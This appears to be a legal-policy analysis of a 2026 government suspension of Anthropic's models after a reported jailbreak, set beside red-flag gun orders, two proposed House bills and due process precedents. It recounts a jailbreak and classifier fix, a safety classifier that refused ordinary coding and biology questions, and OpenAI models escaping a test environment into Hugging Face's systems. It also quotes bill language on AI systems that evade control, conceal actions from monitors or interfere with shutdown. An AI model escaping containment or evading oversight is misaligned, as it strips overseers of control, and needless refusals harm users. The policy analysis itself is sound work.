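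Still, a jailbreak may be able to do more than a demonstration shows. Officials could reasonably have worried that the same technique, used on harder targets, would unlock the abilities that set Mythos apart from other models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities. But on June 12 the public version was three days old, and neither side could have known how far a determined attacker would get with it. That uncertainty is a fair argument for acting quickly, but a weaker one for keeping the models offline once testers had had a week or two to try.

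### More than one reason

Officials gave other reasons besides the jailbreak. They suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). The White House had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use the model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the organization, a global telecom firm, without needing to be threatened. One official said the new models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

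These reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic could address the jailbreak by repairing Fable's safeguards and the worry about China by vetting Mythos customers more strictly, but it could do nothing about the state of the government's own computers. The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block.

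Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. The administration denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. Two weeks later, however, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, which suggests that its concern went beyond one company. None of this establishes a motive, but the motive would have mattered less if someone with no stake in the dispute had made the decision.

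### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company had come to Washington hoping to show that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found its first changes inadequate, a US official told Axios. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still fail against one method.

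The new classifier used in the repair blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable had become worse at coding tasks and refused basic questions about biology.

Anthropic also accepted conditions that had little to do with the original flaw. In the letter that lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look proactively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organizations. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant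 to national security, along with their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't tell which promises the government required in exchange for lifting the controls.

Only the classifier fixed the existing problem, since promises about future models don't make the current ones safer. Some of these commitments may be good policy, but the government obtained them while it was keeping the company's main product offline.

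In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said this order had not met those standards. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued for such a power and asked for protection against political favoritism.

The administration already had the outline of a process. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, but agencies had until August to work out the details, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June 12 letter imposed the kind of mandatory approval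 that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier.

### How it compares with a red-flag order

| Feature | Typical red-flag order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | A judge | The commerce secretary |
| Evidence | A sworn petition | Amazon's report and unpublished government tests |
| Stated grounds | Specific facts about the respondent | Two legal provisions and a general risk of diversion |
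| Hearing | Within about two weeks | None |
| Expiry | About two weeks for the interim order | None: "until further notice" |
| Outcome | A ruling on whether the danger was proved | A letter lifting the controls, with no published findings |

Anthropic's executives could argue with cabinet members for hours before the order arrived, while most gun owners can't argue their case before a red-flag order is issued. But those cabinet members wanted the models taken down, and the same administration assessed the evidence, issued the order, judged the repair and negotiated the terms of release.

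The government also didn't require a sworn statement, and Jassy passed on Amazon's finding by telephone. There is no sign that Amazon misrepresented the finding. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, which makes it more credible than a rival would have been. A sworn petition would mainly have helped by forcing someone to write down exactly what the jailbreak did, and in which tests.

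Lutnick's letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, but did not explain which uses Fable or Mythos made possible. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic was working from a report that it "believed" was the basis for the order. Written reasons like those Michigan requires of its judges would help a developer more than a gun owner, because a developer can often fix the problem once it knows what it is.

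The missing end date probably affected the length of the suspension less than one might expect. The suspension lasted nineteen days, well within Delaware's maximum of forty-five for an interim order. In Florida, where the limit is fourteen, the hearing would have been due by June 26, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 back for approved users. But an expiry date would have changed the bargaining. The license requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes the letter from a Bloomberg report. The government had no deadline to prove its case or lift the suspension, so Anthropic's fastest way out was to agree to terms. Even the partial release on June 26 was provisional, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department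 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The ending also gave other developers little guidance. No court ruled on whether a narrow jailbreak that yields nothing new is sufficient grounds for a suspension, and Lutnick's public explanation was a post on X about having worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

A judge might well have granted an interim order on June 12. Most states require only something like probable cause for one, and the government had a report from a credible company, apparently backed by the NSA, about a model that its maker considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. The red-flag procedure would have made more difference two weeks later. By then Anthropic could have shown the judge its results from other models, and the government would have had to explain why Fable should stay offline when a much weaker model could write the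 same exploit.

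## How close do the bills in Congress come to a red-flag order?

On July 23, 2026, six weeks after the Anthropic suspension began, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government order a frontier model offline. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would create a system of audits and incident reports for AI developers, and section 8 would let the government issue emergency orders. The much shorter *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require companies to be able to shut down their models and let the government order a shutdown.

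The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a red-flag order. It provides for a quick first order, a hearing, and a longer order, and both orders expire. But the commerce secretary would both issue the order and run the hearing.

### When the FRONTIER Act would allow an order

The secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices.

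The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies how large the harm must be, which gun statutes seldom do, but not how likely it must be. A "material" risk could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. The drafters took the definition almost word for word from SB 53, a California transparency law, where it helps determine what developers must disclose. The vagueness matters little there, because at worst a developer files an unnecessary report.

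The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers any catastrophic risk that exists now, including the risk from a model that might help a terrorist in five years' time. A court would probably look for a stricter meaning, since otherwise the word "imminent" would have no effect. The drafters could settle the matter by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur before a court could hold a hearing.

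The secretary also doesn't have to weigh the model's benefits when deciding whether to take it away from everyone who uses it, although the bill calls for balancing benefits against risks when outside auditors assess a developer's precautions.

Marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, was the main technical dispute in June, and the bill handles it awkwardly. Only help that "is not publicly available" counts toward the weapons ground, which would have favored Anthropic, which found that other public models could write the same exploit. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information comes from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so pointing to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 would not have met it. The restriction has a rationale, since without it every developer could excuse its model by pointing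 to everyone else's, but suspending one of several equally capable models protects hardly anyone.

### The provisional order

The secretary can issue the interim order, which the bill calls a provisional order, on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. Nobody has to file a sworn petition. The closest equivalent is a referral from the licensed outside auditors that the largest developers must hire. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic cosponsor. The secretary doesn't have to act on the referral and can act without one.

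Before issuing the order, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem, unless the imminence of the risk "forecloses" this. In that case the secretary must serve a written explanation with the order and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. Michigan's judges likewise have to decide separately whether a case can wait. The FRONTIER Act is more generous than the usual gun law because it requires notice by default. But it sets no minimum notice period, so a phone call with a ninety-minute deadline, which is how Anthropic's side described June 12, might be enough.

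The order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances that create the risk. It must also set out the restrictions, a timetable for complying, the criteria for lifting the order, and any corrective action that would remove the danger. Anthropic had none of this in writing on the night it shut down Fable. Gun owners seldom get instructions for ending a red-flag order either.

An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only while a specified safeguard is missing. It can also cover training a model and using it inside the company, as well as public access. Unless the order exempts them, it covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on the model's outputs. A developer that fixed the flaw by retraining would therefore still need the secretary to lift the order before releasing the repaired version.

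### The calendar

The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to apply for an expedited hearing. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service or 7 days after the decision, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it sooner.

Suppose the bill had been law on June 12, 2026, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had served a provisional order on Anthropic that day. The dates below assume he took all the time the bill allows.

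| Step | Anthropic applies on June 13 | Anthropic applies on June 22, the last day | Anthropic never applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing decision due | July 13 | July 22 | No hearing |
| Earliest final order | July 13 | July 22 | June 23 |
| Provisional order lapses | July 20 | July 27 | July 27 |
| Final order would lapse, if issued the day before that | October 17 | October 24 | October 24 |

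With the late application, seven days after the decision would be July 29, so the 45-day limit applies first. Applying on June 13 brings the lapse date forward by a week, or more if the secretary decides quickly. From June 20 on, the application date no longer affects the latest possible lapse date.

A secretary who misses the decision deadline gains little. The seven-day countdown wouldn't start, so the provisional order could run to day 45. But if the application was timely, the secretary can't issue a final order without deciding on that application. The secretary also can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Anthropic could have restored its models on July 27.

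Thirty-one days from order to decision is still slow compared with gun cases, where most states hold the hearing in about two weeks. The real suspension of Fable ended on July 1, before the decision would have been due on any of these schedules. The developer can seek a faster decision by asking the secretary to rescind the order. The secretary must answer within fourteen days, so a request made on June 13 would have been due an answer by June 27. A developer's lawyers would presumably file both applications at once.

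### What the government has to prove

At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The developer gets any technical assessment the department prepared and "all information on which the Secretary relied". That disclosure would have been a great improvement in June. But the provision makes no exception for classified intelligence. If part of the case were a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to a model, the department would probably resist handing over its sources.

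The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is close to probable cause. If courts read the bill the same way, the secretary would need no more proof at the hearing than a Connecticut officer needs for an order lasting two weeks.

For a final order, the secretary must make a formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk and set out the facts and reasons in writing. Nearly all red-flag laws raise the standard of proof at this stage, but the bill does not.

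If the secretary has published testing methods relevant to the finding, the department must apply them and attach the results. A secretary who has published no methods avoids this requirement, so the rule discourages publishing them. The secretary must also consult a new under secretary for AI security, but appoints this official and can overrule them.

A final order lasts ninety days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to ninety days each, by making a new finding based on the current facts. This suits AI models in one way, because someone has to check whether the danger remains. But a renewal doesn't require another hearing, so a model could stay offline for years after a single hearing about its first few weeks. Delaware, by contrast, requires a new hearing for each renewal.

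The rules for ending an order early are much better for the respondent than those in gun cases. The secretary must rescind the order if the developer meets the criteria stated in it, or if the risk would no longer be imminent without the restriction. A developer could also ask again for the order to be lifted whenever it had new facts, while a Delaware gun owner has to wait a year between requests.

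### Limits on the courts

No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse, or rescinded it after reaching a deal, no court would decide whether the evidence justified it. A nineteen-day suspension like the one in June would fit within the provisional period. The secretary would have to follow the criteria in the order, but no judge could enforce them during those weeks, so the government would keep much of the bargaining power it had in June. Whether the Constitution allows such a long wait for a judge is a separate question.

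Once an order is final, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn the order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge mainly checks whether the secretary considered the relevant evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, whereas a judge at a red-flag hearing decides whether the danger is real.

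The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions for security and trade secrets, but not provisional orders or refusals to rescind. Congressional committees would get a copy of every order within three days. If a provisional order lapsed without a final one, customers would know that the model had been unavailable for six weeks but might never find out why.

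A developer that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also bind others who knowingly take part in the forbidden use, which could include cloud companies that resell the model.

### Would the bill have prevented the June letter?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once to block any other attempt. The clause looks like a direct response to the events of June, but it leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover restrictions imposed for other reasons. Lutnick's letter relied on export-control law and the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future secretary could send a similar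 letter and deny that catastrophic risk was a reason for it.

The clause applies if that risk forms a "substantial part" of the grounds, so the developer would have to show the government's actual reason for acting. In June, Anthropic could have pointed to David Sacks's public explanation that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. An administration more careful about its public statements would leave less evidence. Congress could remove the need for this proof by making section 8 the only way to cut off a deployed model in an emergency, whatever reason the government gives. That would also restrict ordinary export enforcement, which may be why the drafters didn't go that far.

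### The AI Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

Lieu's bill gives the power to the secretary of homeland security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It covers companies that sell access to AI systems built with more than $100 million of computing and that earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to keep a working means of shutting their systems down.

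The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. This is the bill's biggest difference from a red-flag law, which is meant to let a judge act on a prediction and disarm someone before a shooting.

The list of incidents is broad, though, and the thresholds are lower than in the FRONTIER Act. Unintended conduct by an AI system counts if it kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. An incident also counts, even without harm, if a system interferes with a lawful shutdown, conceals what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, the last of these could cover a coding assistant that rewrites a whole program when asked to correct one line. The main protection against overreaction is that the secretary's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of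 the incident.

The bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have authorized the June suspension. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable, and nobody reported that an attacker had used it.

The company has 48 hours to petition the same secretary for reconsideration. The secretary then has five days to decide, and the petition is considered refused if the secretary doesn't answer. If the order had come on June 12, the petition would have been due by June 14 and the answer by June 19. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company could also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, at any time until August 11. It would reach a court much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but an appeals court normally works from the agency's written record, so the company might never get to question the government's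 experts.

The order has no end date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it, partly because the trigger is a past incident. A finding that the incident occurred will remain true even if the model becomes safe, so it can't be used to decide when to restore the model. If Congress wants a past incident to start the process, it needs a different test for continuing the order, based on the danger that remains.

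Some of the AI Kill Switch Act's smaller provisions would be worth copying. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, which protects the evidence, and must tell users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. The government must verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review. The company is also entitled to a hearing before the government fines it up to $20 million a day for disobeying, although the bill offers no hearing on the shutdown itself.

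### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. The incident is a good case for examining the two bills because it began in a test but led to a real intrusion into another company.

The FRONTIER Act clearly covers this kind of conduct. Models that break into another company's systems without meaningful human oversight have carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. A loss of control is a "critical safety incident", which OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours.

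An emergency order would need more. The secretary would have to show that further development or use of the models created a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, though not that this intrusion had caused either. The secretary would argue that models able to get into Hugging Face might also get into a hospital network or an electricity company. OpenAI could reply that it had stopped the test and closed the gap, so the risk had passed. The outcome would depend on how capable the models were and how reliable the new containment was, and outside experts could examine both. If the secretary won, a sensible order would restrict internal testing, because cutting off the public would achieve nothing unless the public service used the same models.

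The AI Kill Switch Act sets a much lower threshold for harm, but it may not cover this incident, which began with a test. The models apparently pursued a goal that OpenAI didn't intend, which would normally make the incident a "loss-of-control scenario". However, the bill counts only conduct "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI could argue that everything the models did followed from a structured test. The government could answer that the test legally ended once the models reached someone else's computers.

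The government has the better argument, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's systems were not part of one. It also makes little sense to exempt a test because its containment failed. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing," and a company facing a shutdown would certainly point that out. The bill also may not cover any model that OpenAI had not yet released, because it applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others. Adding a sentence to each definition would resolve both problems.

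The five days between the two disclosures also matter, because an order has to name a developer and the victim of an attack may not know whose model was responsible. Lieu's bill would let the secretary subpoena documents and testimony. The FRONTIER Act relies on companies to report and gives the secretary no comparable power to investigate.

### The two bills beside a red-flag order

| Feature | Typical red-flag order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
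|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A judge, at a petitioner's request | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary |
| Ground | A risk of violence or suicide | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Notice before the first order | Usually none | Required, unless the risk is too urgent | None required |
| Length of the first order | About two weeks | At most 45 days | No end date |
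| Hearing | Automatic in most states, before a judge | On request, before the secretary or a chosen hearing officer | None, only a request for reconsideration |
| Proof at that stage | Usually clear and convincing evidence | "Adequate evidence" | No standard stated |
| Longer order | Up to a year in most states | 90 days, renewable without a hearing | The first order simply continues |
| When a court can examine the evidence | From the start | Only after a final order | From the start, on appeal |

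The largest difference between the FRONTIER Act and a red-flag law is that, under the act, the agency that issues the order also runs the hearing. The secretary would decide that a model was dangerous, order the developer to withdraw it, and then rule on whether the department's own evidence was adequate. The secretary could appoint a hearing officer, but the bill neither requires that person to come from outside the department nor protects them from dismissal.

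A judge in a gun case may also hear the same matter twice and be reluctant to admit a mistake, but the judge didn't gather the evidence or choose to bring the case. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick, who had wanted Anthropic's models offline, could have chosen the person who decided whether the evidence justified taking them offline. With an independent decision-maker, the low standard of proof and the month-long wait would still be weaknesses, but the developer would have a realistic chance of winning. The Kill Switch Act also lacks an independent decision-maker, because a company can ask only the secretary who issued the order to reconsider it.

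### Arguments for and against

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin praises it for focusing on a handful of companies. The best argument for section 8 is speed. A secretary who had to persuade a judge in the first week might lose because the judge didn't understand the tests, and one wrongly restored model could do more harm than several weeks of wrongful suspension. This argument is strong for the first few days but weakens as the weeks pass, because by then the government should be able to explain its evidence to someone outside the department.

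Supporters of the Kill Switch Act include ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, three groups that campaign on AI risk. Their strongest argument is that an order is of little use if the company has never built or tested a way to carry it out. The FRONTIER Act does not explicitly require companies to do so.

Other safety advocates want Congress to go much further than emergency powers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations before deployment. They also urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The letter concerned the Senate's own plans, but this last objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from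 imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The bill's sponsors name laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that the emergency powers California and members of Congress proposed in November have undefined triggers and untested shutdown controls. The criticism of triggers is only partly right about the FRONTIER Act, which gives exact figures for deaths and damage but leaves the secretary to judge the probability of those harms without guidance from the statute.

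### Where the bills stand

Neither bill is law. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 19, three House members released an outline of another proposal (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 dies, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. Their chances may be better next year. The November elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

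If Congress took up both bills again, it would need to reconcile them. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would block a Kill Switch order based on imminent catastrophic risk unless Lieu's bill expressly referred to section 8.

Executive Order 14409, issued June 2, does not authorize any official to suspend a deployed model, though parts of it could be mistaken for emergency powers. It provides for voluntary early access to certain frontier models for up to thirty days before release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). It also creates a voluntary clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and tells CISA to issue binding directives on defending the government's own computer systems, as Roll Call reported in *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

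The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might find a danger that would justify an emergency order, but the accord gives the government no power to issue one, so an administration that wanted to act quickly would probably turn again to the export controls it used in June.

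## What does the US Constitution require when a product is suspended before a hearing?

The government can sometimes suspend a product before holding a hearing, but it needs a good reason not to wait, and it must hold the hearing soon afterwards. This rule comes from the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states in the same way. Companies count as persons here, so an AI developer can claim due process just as a gun owner can. How much process it gets, and when, depends on a balancing test that the Supreme Court set out in a dispute over disability benefits.

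### The balancing test

Officials stopped George Eldridge's Social Security payments after reading his doctors' reports and his written reply. He argued that they owed him a hearing in person first. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court disagreed, and it told judges to weigh three things in such cases:

- the private interest, meaning how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it
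- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure

Eldridge lost because written medical reports are fairly reliable and because he could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won.

A gun owner has a strong private interest, because a red-flag order suspends a constitutional right and may bring police into the home. The risk of error is also substantial, because the judge has to predict the owner's behavior after hearing only one side. A hearing beforehand would reduce that risk, but advance notice could set off the shooting or suicide the order is meant to prevent. The government's interest therefore usually prevails for about the first two weeks.

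A developer has a better argument than a gun owner for being heard first. It mostly stands to lose money and reputation, which courts give less weight than personal freedoms, though the sums may be enormous. But hearing from the developer first is more useful, because it knows its model better than the officials do and can often check their claims within days. Warning a developer is also much less risky for the government than warning a gun owner.

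In 1997, Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, compared the *Mathews* test to a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that a mistaken suspension would cost a developer $1 billion, and that two days' notice would make such a mistake 20 percentage points less likely. The notice is worth $200 million. If the feared attack would do $1 billion of damage, skipping the notice makes sense only if there is more than a 20 percent chance that waiting two days would allow an attack that an immediate suspension would have prevented. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Judges don't work with numbers like these, and nobody could estimate them well. But the example shows why judges need to consider what could happen during the notice period as well as how dangerous the model is.

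### When the government may act first

The government's most useful precedent is *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). The company sold Nutrilite, a food supplement, with a booklet that federal officials considered misleading, though nobody claimed that the product was poisonous. The officials found probable cause without a hearing, and the government seized the product in eleven separate actions. The Court upheld the procedure because each seizure led to a court case in which the company could contest the charge. It held that when only property is at stake, a hearing and a judicial decision at some stage are enough. This reasoning could support an AI order if a court case followed the order. Justice Robert Jackson dissented. He cited the trial court's finding that officials had brought so many cases in order to harass the company, and he took seriously the company's complaint that officials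 could destroy a business before it was heard.

Congress wrote tighter limits into the mining law that the Court considered in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). Federal inspectors had to close a mine at once if a violation put the public in imminent danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The law counted a danger to the public as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before anyone could fix it. The operator could ask the interior secretary for temporary relief, the secretary had to answer within five days, and the operator could then go to court. The Supreme Court upheld the law, partly because its criteria were specific enough to limit mistakes.

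That definition would suit AI models well, because it compares the time until the harm with the time needed to fix the problem. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives requires only that the risk be "present or impending". The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was weaker still, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". An order under either would be harder to defend by citing *Hodel*.

In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended John Barchi, a harness horse trainer, for fifteen days after a test found a drug in one of his horses. The Supreme Court allowed officials to suspend him on probable cause before a full hearing. But state law set no deadline for the hearing afterwards, so Barchi could easily have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court held that this violated due process, since the state had little reason to delay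 the hearing once he was suspended. Fable 5's nineteen-day suspension also came with no scheduled hearing, so *Barchi* would have been one of Anthropic's best precedents.

A fixed deadline can still be long. James Mallen was president of a small Iowa bank when a grand jury indicted him for making false statements, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, suspended him without a prior hearing. The law gave the agency thirty days to hold a hearing and another sixty to decide. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court unanimously accepted this schedule after weighing the harm from the delay, the government's reason for it and the likelihood that the first decision was wrong. The Court gave the indictment great weight in judging that likelihood, because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause. An agency that suspends an AI model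 based on its own tests would lack such independent support unless outside testers had reached the same conclusion.

*Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) shows the risk of letting a private party seek an order before a hearing. A man suing Brian Doehr for assault asked a court to attach Doehr's house to secure any damages he might win. The attachment would make the house hard to sell or borrow against. The judge granted the request on a five-sentence sworn statement, without hearing from Doehr and with nothing to suggest that he was about to sell. The Supreme Court held the procedure unconstitutional, even though Doehr kept living in the house and could have a hearing soon afterwards. A developer likewise keeps its model during a suspension, and after *Doehr* the government could not dismiss the loss as partial or temporary. Four justices would also have required the person seeking the attachment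 to post a bond against the cost of a mistake. If an AI statute let a competitor petition for an order, a bond would be a sensible safeguard.

### How courts have treated red-flag laws

The Supreme Court ruling closest to red-flag laws concerned a domestic violence order. A Texas court had found that Zackey Rahimi posed a credible threat to his former girlfriend, and federal law barred him from having guns while the court's order lasted. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld that ban 8–1, holding that the government may temporarily disarm someone whom a court has found to be a credible threat to another person's physical safety. The justices relied on old laws that required dangerous people to post a bond or punished people for menacing others with weapons.

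*Rahimi* supports the longer red-flag order more directly than the interim one, and it doesn't settle whether a judge can issue the interim order without hearing the respondent. The federal ban applies only if the person had notice and a chance to take part in a hearing, and Rahimi had agreed to the order against him. The case also concerned the Second Amendment, not due process.

State appeals courts have generally upheld red-flag laws, including provisions that let a judge or the police act before a hearing. In *Redington v. State* (2013), an Indiana court rejected a gun owner's claims that the state's law was too vague and that the police had taken his property without compensation. A Florida court held in *Davis v. Gilchrist County Sheriff's Office* (2019) that "significant danger" was a clear enough standard for the longer order. Some New York trial judges struck down their state's law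 because it allowed a court to disarm people as dangerous without a doctor's opinion, but an appeals court reversed one of those decisions in *R.M. v. C.M.* (2024).

These rulings would help defend an AI statute with the same structure. They would be less useful for showing that a particular suspension couldn't wait for a hearing, because judges in gun cases can assume that warning the owner is dangerous, while the government would have to prove that warning a developer is.

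### What a developer can claim

A developer has no gun rights and can't be jailed, so it lacks the personal liberties that courts protect most carefully. If an AI law doesn't restrict speech, Congress needs only a rational basis for allowing suspensions. The developer's stronger claims are about procedure.

Anthropic clearly has property in its software, contracts and business. The government could argue that an export control takes none of this away, because the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That would be a fair answer if the June order had affected only foreign customers, but Anthropic also lost its American customers, as the government apparently intended. The constitutional claim would have mattered more than usual in court because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial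 review.

A developer can also argue that it lacked fair notice of the rules. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against broadcasters because regulators had applied a new policy on brief indecency to programs that had already aired. A developer fined for releasing a model with a narrow jailbreak could make the same argument if no rule had clearly prohibited such a flaw. The argument is weaker against a suspension, which is supposed to prevent harm rather than punish, just as a city can close an unsafe bridge even if the builder broke no rule.

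Users probably have no right to their own hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), residents of a Philadelphia nursing home wanted a hearing before the government cut off the home's funding, which would have forced many of them to move. The Court ruled against them because the government was acting against the home and only indirectly affected its residents. The same reasoning would apply to any due process claim by Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June shutdown. If Congress wants someone to speak for users at the hearing, it will have to say so in the statute.

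### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 two federal courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had given Anthropic enough notice before blacklisting it. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it didn't, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to cases in two courts.

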